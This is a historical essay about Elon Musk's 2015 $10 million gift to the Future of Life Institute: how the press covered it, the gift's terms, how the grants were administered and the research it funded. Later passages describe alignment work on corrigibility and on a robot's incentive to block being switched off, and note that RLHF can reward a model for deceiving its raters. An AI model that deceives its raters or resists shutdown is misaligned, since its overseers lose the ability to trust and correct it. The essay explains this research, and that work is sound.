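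This story comes from Tegmark, but other sources support parts of it. FLI's programme lists Musk as a speaker that afternoon, and Wired reported that he was on stage at the closed conference. The reason for the delay is also believable. Musk had told the MIT audience in October that SpaceX would soon try to land a rocket on a floating platform, with at best a 50 percent chance of success on the first attempt. Much of the press reported only his "demon" remark about AI from that session, so SpaceX's staff had good reason to think that AI could draw coverage away from their rocket.

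The landing failed, but the rocket delivered its cargo to orbit. The gift became public on January 15, eleven days after the announcement.

### First the letter, then the money

Musk announced the gift in a tweet that linked to FLI's statement and joked that AI was "all fun & games until someone loses an I". In the statement he pointed to the leading researchers who had spoken up for AI safety. He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million that day.

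Because the letter had come out four days earlier, Musk could present himself as a donor following expert advice, a more modest role than the one he had played at MIT. Reporters accepted this. Robohub quoted him directly after a sentence about the letter. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* said that "Musk isn't some outlier" and mentioned the researchers who had signed it. Stop Killer Robots described the gift as a way to do what the letter called for.

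The statement is misleading as a history of Musk's decision. He had offered the money on December 27, more than two weeks before the letter came out. Kramer noted that Musk had told CNBC in June 2014 that AI might have a dangerous outcome. Musk also already knew some of the leading researchers. He had invested in Vicarious and, before Google bought it, in DeepMind, and the founders of both had signed the letter. Some signatories could also hope to benefit from the gift, since FLI planned to give most of the grant money to AI researchers.

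There is some truth in it, though. Russell had co-written the op-ed calling for such research in the spring of 2014, before Musk had any connection with FLI. The conference participants had discussed and improved the list of research priorities, so Musk was paying for work that people in the field had said they wanted. And until January 15, at least, most of the thousands who signed online didn't know the money existed, so they could not have expected a share of it.

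The order of events helped Musk, probably by luck. Without the rocket launch, he would have announced the sum to a room full of people on January 4, and the news might well have leaked before FLI released the letter. The letter could then have looked as if a billionaire had bought it. Tegmark describes the delay as a favour to SpaceX and never suggests that FLI planned it for this effect.

### How the press reported the gift

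Robohub, a robotics website, took its headline from FLI and wrote that Musk was paying to "keep AI beneficial". Most of the other headlines mentioned robots or films. Engadget's mentioned Skynet. The Christian Science Monitor ran *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, and socalTECH ran *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies*. The Mary Sue's headline began "Elon Musk Donates $10 Million to Make Sure A.I. Research Doesn't Bring" and ended with "Age of Ultron", the title of a forthcoming *Avengers* film about a murderous robot. The Daily Dot joked about killer robots in the body of its article.

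| Report | People quoted or cited | Account of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robohub | Musk, Tegmark | None, beyond the hope that AI systems will do "what we want them to do" |
| The Christian Science Monitor | Tegmark, Bostrom, Tallinn | A superintelligence might fulfil a request in a harmful way and prevent people from changing its goals |
| Engadget | Musk, Hawking, the letter's signatories | Computers might stop listening to people once they no longer need them |
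| The Daily Dot | Musk, the actor Mark Ruffalo | A threat to civilisation, with no explanation |
| The Mary Sue | Musk, Tegmark, Krakovna | "Unstoppable AI destroying all of humanity", told as a joke |
| socalTECH | Musk | "Runaway" AI, with a reminder of the demon |

Tegmark thinks stories like these tend to contain three mistakes: that a dangerous machine must be conscious, that it must be evil, and that it must be a robot. In his view, a capable system with the wrong goals could do harm with only an internet connection.

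Apart from its headline, the Christian Science Monitor's article does fairly well by this standard. It used Bostrom's example of a superintelligence, neither evil nor a robot, that people have programmed to make them happy and that does so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The picture was an ordinary news photograph of Musk at a car industry event in Detroit. But the article also brought up consciousness again by asking how people could predict a being that had become "sentient". Engadget's short account came closer to describing a rebellion, with computers that "realize they don't need us".

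The Mary Sue's headline was perhaps the silliest, but its article contained some of the most useful information. It reprinted long passages from FLI's statement, including the news that FLI would hold an open competition and that applicants could come from industry as well as universities. The Ultron joke came from a tweet by Mark Ruffalo, who was promoting *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and had shared a news story about the open letter with the film's hashtag. The Daily Dot included his tweet in its report on the gift, and The Mary Sue credited The Daily Dot as its source.

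Apart from Ruffalo, everyone in the middle column was either Musk, a founder or adviser of FLI, or a signatory of its letter. Nobody seems to have asked a sceptic such as Rodney Brooks. This omission doesn't fit Tegmark's general complaint that the media make AI safety look more controversial than it is. The January reports exaggerated the danger or made fun of it, but they left out the controversy almost entirely. A reader could have concluded that experts all feared killer robots, when many of them thought the subject was a waste of time.

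FLI used the publicity. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) gave readers of FLI's website a sample of the coverage, including The Christian Science Monitor's.

### The July coverage

FLI announced on July 1, 2015, that it had chosen 37 research teams to fund. Tegmark writes that this was the first time the response to FLI's activities was "fairly nuanced and free of killer-robot pictures". He thought people were finally beginning to realize that there was useful work to do.

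The best evidence for this is Vanian's (2015) Fortune article, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*. Vanian told readers that the disasters in question were not the Hollywood kind with terminators or robots that gain consciousness, which corrects two of the three mistakes Tegmark identified. He then described specific projects. One team wanted to know who should be liable when a self-driving car runs a red light. Another wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, so that a person could ask a stock-trading program why it was doing so well and find out if it was breaking the law.

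He also interviewed Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI. Dewey compared AI research to a nuclear power station, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure that it doesn't blow up. The comparison presented safety as a normal part of engineering. The accompanying picture showed Musk talking to reporters.

The BBC's headline is harder to reconcile with Tegmark's memory. The Oxford Martin School's website preserves the article as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a headline that contains one of the three mistakes he listed and makes Musk the hero. The article itself is calm. It mentions a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", and quotes Bostrom on a planned research centre at Oxford and Cambridge and Tegmark saying the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues".

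Like the BBC, other outlets ran alarming headlines. TimesLIVE in South Africa published *Musk sets out to slay demon* (2015), although the article said that many of the projects were about better modelling of how AI systems make decisions. The headline of Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure* (2015) ended with the hope that AI wouldn't "end up killing us all". About a week later, the outlet ran *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding to ensure A.I*, which described the goal as ensuring that AI "doesn't turn out evil". Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015) referred to AI "taking over the world".

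Some July headlines were calmer. CIO's *Future of Life* (2015) kept FLI's word "beneficial", and NBC News' *Elon Musk-backed Group Awards Millions in Grants to Keep Us Safe from AI* was only mildly alarming. Including Fortune's, three of the eight July headlines were fairly sober, compared with one of the five about the gift in January. This is a slight improvement at most, and thirteen headlines are far too few to settle the matter. Tegmark's colleagues had found hundreds of articles about the open letter alone, so he had a much wider view of the coverage, but he also had a reason to notice signs that his campaign was working.

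He is nearly right about the pictures. NBC News used a picture of a real robot holding a power tool at a robotics contest. The later Business Insider article credited its picture to "mgm", so it was probably a still from a film. The pictures don't necessarily show killer robots, but they have little to do with the research.

The text below the headlines did improve by July, because FLI had more to show reporters. In January it had a famous donor, a large sum and a list of worthy aims, and a reporter with an hour to write a story could do little with those except explain what Musk was afraid of. In July it had 37 projects with budgets and research questions. Editors usually write the headlines, and Musk's fear was still the quickest way to tell readers what the story was about. TimesLIVE and Business Insider both repeated the remark about summoning a demon that he had made at MIT more than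 eight months earlier.

Musk also got more credit than the figures supported. The BBC reported that FLI would use his $10 million to fund the 37 projects. FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), put the awards at about $7 million, some of it from another donor, Open Philanthropy.

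## The terms of the gift

FLI could use only $6 million of Musk's $10 million for the 37 projects, and had to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years.

Neither Musk nor FLI seems to have published a gift agreement. The fullest account of the terms is GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why Open Philanthropy added its own money. GiveWell is a charity evaluator whose staff worked on Open Philanthropy's grants at the time. The page describes a $6 million cap and equal yearly payments. This description is probably accurate, because FLI's staff read the page before GiveWell published it.

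It is less clear which of these terms Musk asked for. The three years probably came from him, because they were already in his first offer to Tegmark. The cap could have been FLI's idea. GiveWell's evidence for the cap is a sentence in FLI's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), that describes the round as the first wave of the $10 million programme, worth about $6 million. FLI expected later rounds to concentrate on whatever had worked best in the first, which is a sensible reason to hold money back. The even payments look more like a donor's condition, since GiveWell describes them as a restriction on the funding Musk provided.

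### FLI's rules for applicants

FLI made many more rules for the researchers, and there is no sign that Musk was involved in making them. The best known limited overhead, the money a university takes from a grant for buildings and administration, to 15% of research costs. A university could add $30,000 to a project with $200,000 of research costs, compared with $100,000 at a rate of 50%. The limit left more of Musk's money for research, but some applicants told GiveWell they were unsure when or whether they should negotiate it with their universities.

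The call for proposals offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and larger grants for research centres on AI policy. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. It also wanted projects that government agencies and companies were unlikely to fund.

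The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned researchers against "fishing for money", which meant relabelling their usual work as safety research. Winners had to report on their progress every year, and a committee could end, reduce, maintain or increase their grants.

FLI also pressed applicants to ask for less money. In an email to those who had passed the first stage, it predicted that $250,000 projects would do much better than $500,000 ones, and that $100,000 projects would do better still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. GiveWell spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant was small. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. GiveWell suspected the pressure on budgets was one reason, and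 that it might partly explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning.

### Who chose the projects

FLI recruited outside experts to review the proposals in confidence. A panel then met in late June 2015 to rank the finalists and settle the budgets. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 16 reviewers. FLI kept their names private, but Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for eleven proposals at the first stage. Ten of them advanced, and four of those won grants.

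None of these accounts mentions Musk taking part in the selection. He sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, so he could have given his opinion informally, but he had no role in the formal process. Musk seems to have set the purpose and amount of the gift, and probably its timing, while FLI wrote the rules and picked the people who judged the proposals.

### Money that FLI couldn't spend

Having to spend the same amount each year caused trouble as soon as researchers proposed projects of different lengths. Suppose FLI has $6 million to spend over three years, $2 million a year, and chooses all its projects in a single round. If one project lasts a year and costs $300,000, FLI has $1.7 million left in the first year for three-year projects. A three-year project normally needs about the same amount every year, so FLI can promise these projects only $1.7 million in each of the next two years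 as well. It would spend $5.4 million in total and leave $600,000 unspent, $300,000 in each of the last two years.

A two-year project creates a milder version of the same problem, since one that costs $300,000 a year leaves $300,000 unused in the third year. GiveWell concluded that FLI could hardly allocate its whole budget if it funded any one-year or two-year projects.

FLI could in theory have spent the idle money later by starting new projects in 2016 or 2017, or by giving larger grants to teams that were doing well, as its renewal rules allowed. But this would not have helped researchers whose good proposals it had turned down in 2015. GiveWell doesn't say whether Musk would have let FLI carry the money over.

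One solution was to stretch the short projects. If the researcher with the $300,000 project agrees to take $100,000 a year for three years, FLI has $1.9 million left in every year and can spend the full $6 million. The researcher gets the same total but has to work more slowly or with fewer people. Howie Lempel, who worked for Open Philanthropy, helped FLI redesign budgets this way. Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost some value without his help. GiveWell reported that many of the researchers asked to stretch their projects agreed.

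The other solution was money without the same restriction. If a second donor pays for the one-year project, FLI can spend all of Musk's $2 million a year on three-year projects. Open Philanthropy's extra grant paid for some of the shorter projects.

Because of how the funding was structured, a three-year grant was really three one-year grants in a row. Some researchers told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan their work and to get their universities to approve new staff. Open Philanthropy called this a minor lesson, but it may not have felt minor to a small team, since a researcher who wants to hire someone for three years needs to know that the third year will be funded.

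### The route of the money

According to FLI's call for proposals, the researchers' grants would come from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity that manages such funds for many technology billionaires. FLI, rather than Musk, would advise the fund on which grants to make.

After the panel had ranked the proposals, FLI announced its recommendations on July 1, 2015, in a list of winners that gives each team's "amount recommended". The fund then had two months to check the winners' institutions before paying the first grants on September 1, according to Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). The community foundation could have refused a recommendation, though charities that run these funds usually follow the advice.

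This explains how the fund was supposed to distribute the money, but not how the fund received it. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* states that the foundation gave FLI the $10 million in 2015, which is almost certainly wrong. Coren's (2020) Quartz review of the foundation's filings, *All the causes Elon Musk’s foundation has donated money to since 2002*, shows that the foundation gave away less than $10 million in total up to 2015.

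The foundation became much richer in 2016, when Musk gave it 1.2 million Tesla shares, and it paid out $65 million over the next three years. But Coren also found that $60 million of its reported giving went to three recipients. YC.org, a research charity set up by the start-up investor Y Combinator, received $10 million, and donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity received $50 million between them. The foundation could not have afforded those gifts before 2016, so they came out of the $65 million and left only about $5 million for everyone else. The foundation could have paid part of the later instalments to the Future of Life Institute directly, but not the whole gift.

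It could also have paid FLI indirectly through the funds at Vanguard or Fidelity. This might explain some of the money from 2016 onwards, but it can't explain the first grants in September 2015.

The simplest explanation is that Musk gave cash or shares to the Silicon Valley fund in his own name. This fits with FLI's documents, in which it always thanks Musk and not his foundation. But people often name the person when a foundation or fund is the legal donor, so it isn't possible to say who the legal donor was. The $4 million that FLI received in 2021 is much easier to trace because the Musk Foundation reported it as a grant, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022).

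### Did Musk pay all of it?

In January 2015, Galef described the gift on FLI's website as a pledge, while CSER wrote that Musk "has provided" the money. FLI's tax returns show how much money came in afterwards, but the totals, collected by ProPublica, combine all donors.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
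| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI's revenue from 2015 to 2018 came to about $10.4 million, spread over the four years. This doesn't show when Musk paid, because he could have put the whole sum into the Silicon Valley fund in 2015 to be paid out in stages.

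The tax returns might also omit money that went straight from the fund to universities. FLI's annual report for 2015 lists $2.9 million in spending, about $1.2 million more than the expenses on its tax return, so some of the first grants probably didn't pass through FLI's accounts. The difference is very close to the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, so that money may not have been Musk's.

After 2015 the two sets of figures nearly agree. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists spending of $2.6 million, its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists $2 million, and its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists $3 million. All three totals include the research grants, so those grants seem to have been in the institute's own accounts by then, whatever the original plan was.

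The annual reports also show that AI research projects received 89% of spending in 2015 and 84%, 61% and 75% in the next three years, for a total of a little over $8 million. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 leaves about $7 million, most of which was probably Musk's.

Counting the grants FLI awarded gives a similar answer. FLI first recommended $7.1 million for the 37 teams. Without Open Philanthropy's share, that is $5.9 million, almost exactly Musk's cap. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists a total of $6.5 million for that round, perhaps because FLI did not renew every grant in full. A second round in 2018 used another $2 million from Musk. Together, the two rounds used $7.3 million to $7.9 million of his money.

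That leaves between $2.1 million and $2.7 million not accounted for by the grants. In the tax figures, FLI's revenue was above $2 million in every year from 2015 to 2019, then fell by $1.9 million in 2020. Five yearly payments of $2 million would produce this pattern and add up to $10 million. FLI also had about $2.4 million in net assets at the end of both 2019 and 2020, roughly the missing amount. So Musk may well have paid everything he promised, with FLI still holding the last part of it in 2020.

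This is only a guess based on totals, though. Another donor could have given a large sum in 2019 and then stopped, and FLI's savings could have come from anyone. In its annual reports for 2017 and 2018, FLI thanks Musk for a "generous donation" but doesn't state how much of the $10 million he had paid. There is good evidence that he paid most of what he promised, but no proof that he paid all of it.

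### Was this a good way to give?

Musk had good reason to be careful, because FLI had never run a grants programme and nobody knew how many researchers would apply or how good their ideas would be. Holding back $4 million let FLI learn from the first round before it spent the rest. It also suited Musk's worry about a false sense of security, since FLI could have changed its rules for the next round if the first projects had turned out to be ordinary research with a new label.

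If Musk sent $2 million each year, he could have threatened to stop paying. If he put all $10 million into the fund at the start, the community foundation owned the money and he couldn't take it back. The restrictions on the gift would still have applied, but he would have had much less power to punish FLI for ignoring his wishes.

Researchers asked for $105 million in 2015, and GiveWell judged that the cap, which left FLI only $6 million to spend, would have forced it to reject a number of promising proposals. Some of those researchers might have moved into AI safety three years earlier if FLI had been able to use the whole gift. But neither Musk nor FLI could have known in 2015 that the proposals would be so good, so the cap was a reasonable precaution.

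Because Musk's gift was restricted to research, FLI depended on other people for nearly everything else. Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI's report for 2015 credits four smaller donors, including the writer Sam Harris, with helping to make its other work possible. Musk's gift also could not help to guarantee FLI's independence. In its *Finances*, FLI says that a "large and unconditional" gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021 helps to do so.

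The restriction also tilted FLI heavily towards AI. Nearly nine-tenths of its 2015 spending went to AI research grants, while its work on nuclear weapons was still exploratory. This probably didn't bother FLI much, since its founders had wanted this kind of money. Restricted gifts do more harm when they fund work the charity would not have chosen.

The even payments are the hardest term to defend. They may have been convenient for Musk, whose wealth was mostly in shares, but they gave him little protection beyond the cap and FLI's yearly reviews. FLI could have promised the same $6 million, checked every project each year, and paid for a one-year project in one year. Instead, it had to persuade researchers to spread their budgets over more years and needed a second donor to help cover the projects that didn't fit the payment schedule.

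## What the money paid for

FLI received about 300 applications for its first round of grants in 2015. The applicants asked for roughly $100 million in total, and FLI had about $7 million to give. It chose 37 projects, or about one in eight.

Musk's gift became public on January 15, and applicants had to send an initial proposal of 300 to 1,000 words by March 1, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals by May 17. Most of the outside reviewers were professors of AI, law or economics, and some came from industry, according to FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). A panel ranked the finalists in late June.

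The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a $1.5 million grant to a research centre and four conference and education grants totalling about $450,000. The other 32 projects shared a little over $5 million, an average of about $160,000 each for up to three years of work.

### What the winners proposed

The research centre was a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge, with Bostrom as lead investigator. He told the BBC, in an article preserved by the Oxford Martin School, that it would study the long-term effects of AI and the policies that might reduce the risks. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

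About a fifth of the round therefore went to FHI and CSER, which already worked on AI risk and had ties to FLI. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition for FLI, was a research fellow at FHI, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER. There is no sign that either man influenced the decision, and in such a small field it would have been hard to find organisers without ties to any applicant. Still, a losing applicant could reasonably have wondered whether these ties affected the outcome.

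Stuart Russell received $342,727 to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them. This is difficult because people often fail to get what they want. Russell's example is that people haven't cured cancer, but a machine shouldn't conclude that they don't care about it (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). Owain Evans at Oxford won $227,212 for a closely related project on habits such as procrastination. A program that assumes people always act in their own best interest might decide that a student who puts off an essay doesn't want to finish it.

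MIRI's main project got $250,000 over three years. Its leader, Benja Fallenstein, proposed to build simplified mathematical models of very powerful AI systems, and compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky working out the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could fly to space. One aim was a better model of a "corrigible" agent, one with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) said the money would pay for workshops and a few person-years of research. AI Impacts, then a project at MIRI, got another $49,310. AI Impacts later produced the estimates of how little the field was spending.

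Other winners worked on problems that would matter even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a former president of the main American association for AI research, wanted people to be able to ask a robot why it had made a choice and then correct it. Her group already had mobile robots that carried out tasks for people, and she planned to analyse their stored sensor data and records of past actions to produce these explanations.

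Heather Roff's $136,000 project was about autonomous weapons. Governments at the United Nations had begun to say that such weapons needed "meaningful human control", but had not defined the phrase. Roff proposed to work out what it should mean and to build a free database of existing weapons that could do some things on their own. The campaign group Article 36 would then take the findings to diplomats.

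### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker GiveWell had helped create, made AI risk one of its priorities in March 2015. FLI's competition was the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic research on the subject, so Open Philanthropy followed it closely. After reading the first proposals, its staff concluded that Musk's $6 million would leave good projects without funding. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. They attended the panel's meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every project the panel had rated among the strongest.

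GiveWell also worried that talented researchers might lose interest in AI safety if FLI rejected their proposals. This was a sensible concern, because many of them were trying the subject for the first time, and a rejection after months of work could easily have led them to drop it.

GiveWell praised FLI for organising the Puerto Rico conference so quickly and for attracting many good proposals. It also praised the panel, which it thought had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety.

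Most of GiveWell's criticisms were about haste and poor communication. Some applicants couldn't tell which kinds of research were eligible, and GiveWell thought that FLI should have planned further ahead and consulted more people who had run grant competitions in AI. Deep learning was under-represented among the winners, which GiveWell thought might be partly due to the pressure for small budgets. One of the few exceptions was Fuxin Li's project, which aimed to estimate how far to trust an image-recognition network's answer, so that a robot wouldn't act dangerously on a wrong one. In hindsight, the shortage of deep learning projects looks like the most serious gap in the round, because deep learning is now the basis of all the leading AI systems.

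FLI was also in an awkward position because it wanted Open Philanthropy's money while Open Philanthropy was relying on it for a frank account of the proposals. FLI passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect.

Open Philanthropy thought the panel had been fair to both insiders and outsiders, but it was not a neutral judge either, because that opinion came partly from insiders. GiveWell disclosed that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell research analysts, and that his predecessor at MIRI now worked for GiveWell.

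### The first results

In April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published an assessment of them. By then, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety, and the figures can't show much more than that. One of the papers listed under Russell's grant is about Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique that can help make almost any AI system more capable.

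Open Philanthropy thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It might have funded nine others itself, and thought they would probably not have happened without the competition. It also liked the grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, and had since supported both. In total, it clearly approved of 15 projects.

Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy. It probably wouldn't have funded them, and it thought some might well have gone ahead anyway. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it thought they were somewhat likely to have done similar work without FLI's money.

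Dewey made several of these judgements. He had helped run the competition before moving to Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work, and he had not evaluated the projects in depth. FLI's staff also read the assessment before it came out. All of this would tend to make the assessment more favourable, so the lukewarm parts are probably more reliable than the praise.

About eight projects ranked too low to win a grant until Open Philanthropy offered its money. Six seemed to have gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected, which is a decent record for projects ranked that low. Howie Lempel, who had handled Open Philanthropy's side of the competition, thought the result was worth the money but was less sure it was worth his time.

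Open Philanthropy was surprised by how little some of the projects cost. Many had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to spend on a single graduate student. It had also become more worried about researchers who called their project AI safety but did the work they would have done anyway. FLI's rules had banned this, and Musk had feared something similar before he agreed to donate.

### What became of Russell's project

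Russell had proposed to turn the problem of learning human preferences into a mathematical game. Within a year of the first payments, he and three co-authors had done so in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016).

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of working out a person's goals from their behaviour. It usually assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn the goal of getting coffee for itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of getting the person what they want easily fixes this. The harder problem is that doing a task efficiently is often a bad way to teach it.

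Their solution is a game with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ (theta), which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot only knows how likely each possible value is. Since the robot does well only when the human does, it has a reason to learn θ, and the human has a reason to teach it.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

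If the human does what is best at that moment, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can tell only that θ is above 0.5, so its best guess is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human gives up 0.04 by making one of each item, worth 1 in total, the robot learns that the human has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

Russell's group then applied the same approach to Bostrom's worry that a machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can either carry out a plan at once or announce it first, giving a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Announcing the plan is worth 6, because the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad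 one, so the robot is better off leaving its off switch alone.

This works only while the robot is unsure. A robot that is certain about what the person wants gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong, and an unsure robot gains less if the person often makes mistakes. MIRI was working on the same problem with its models of corrigible agents.

FLI deserves only some of the credit for this research. Russell had already described the central idea in his grant proposal, and the acknowledgements in *The Off-Switch Game* and a later related paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), list FLI among several funders. Open Philanthropy noted that Russell also had about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5,555,550 from Open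 Philanthropy, sixteen times his FLI grant (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). FLI paid for some of the work before that much larger sum arrived.

Researchers now call these problems assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell, reports that for years researchers studied only tiny versions, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard way to train AI assistants. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they rate highly. A model can therefore do well by fooling the people who rate it. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing from deceiving them.

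Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant gets one point for every block that it or the player correctly places or removes, and loses one for every mistake. A standard learning method failed badly because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

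The researchers then trained an assistant that predicts the player's actions and goals and uses those predictions to plan. A simulated player working alone finished about 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the new assistant, the pair finished about 80%, and the player needed 158 actions. The assistant could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single extra block, it removed the rest. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

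This was a big step up from 20 goals, but a Minecraft player has an exact plan for the house, while people often ask an AI assistant for help with things they have only half thought through. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that assistance games could eventually replace RLHF in training language models, but had not tried it.

More than ten years after Russell's grant, theoretical work on assistance games also continues. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn as they go. In the long run, the pair are guaranteed to do at least about 63% as well as the best joint strategy they could have chosen with hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. However, assistance games have not become the usual way to train AI assistants.

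### MIRI after the grant

MIRI's later funding was also much larger than what it got from FLI. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research agenda, and then $3.75 million over three years. The second grant was fifteen times the $250,000 FLI gave for Fallenstein's project. Open Philanthropy's staff already knew MIRI well, so FLI's grant probably had little to do with either decision.

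### The 2018 round

FLI ran a second competition in 2018, this time only for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. It explained in its call for proposals that many new funders and research groups had entered AI safety since 2015, but that most were working on nearer-term problems.

In 2015 FLI had planned to build on the best of the first round, but only two of the ten winners in 2018, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, had led projects in that round. FLI did fix one of the earlier problems by giving applicants more than nine weeks to write their initial proposals, compared with about six in 2015.

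The ten grants came to almost exactly $2 million and ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. The two largest went to Allan Dafoe at Yale, for a programme on AI governance, and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. Another $224,747 went to The Anh Han at Teesside University to study how to get developers who are racing each other to keep to safety agreements.

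Musk's original pledge almost certainly paid for these grants. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, published on FLI's website, Conn (2018) wrote that Musk had donated the money and that both rounds were part of his $10 million. The call for proposals had described the competition as the second round of the programme announced in January 2015, and FLI thanked Musk for the $2 million in its report for 2018. All this evidence comes from FLI, but it had little reason to credit an old gift falsely, since a charity would normally prefer to announce a new one.

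The pledge may not have covered the cost of running the competition. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in general support, mainly to organise a call for technical research on AI risk, probably the 2018 call.

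## Whether the gift made AI risk research more respectable

In March 2014, FLI chose making AI safety research mainstream as its first major goal, and it wanted the grants to help achieve this. Tegmark appealed to that goal when he talked Musk out of withdrawing in December.

A subject is respectable, or legitimate, when people can take it seriously without having to apologise for it, even if they disagree about it. An AI researcher who expects superintelligence in three hundred years, if ever, might still accept a paper on controlling it as ordinary science.

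What makes a subject respectable depends on the audience. Among AI researchers, a subject is respectable if a young scientist can publish on it without harming their career. Funders must be able to defend a grant to a board or a minister. The public only has to see the danger as a real issue rather than a film plot. For much of 2015, AI risk was better known to newspaper readers than it was respected by computer scientists.

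### What a famous donor can add

Musk drew attention to AI risk research, endorsed it, and paid people to do it. Each of these probably affected different people.

Musk had been drawing attention to AI risk since August 2014 without spending any money. Attention helps because the public can't take a subject seriously before hearing of it, but it doesn't guarantee respect. AI risk gained very little respect from the January 2015 headlines about robot uprisings, despite all the attention they drew.

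An endorsement persuades only people who trust the endorser's judgement. Another technology investor might well have taken Musk's $10 million as a sign that AI risk research was worthwhile. An AI professor had less reason to, because Musk had invested in AI companies but had never done AI research.

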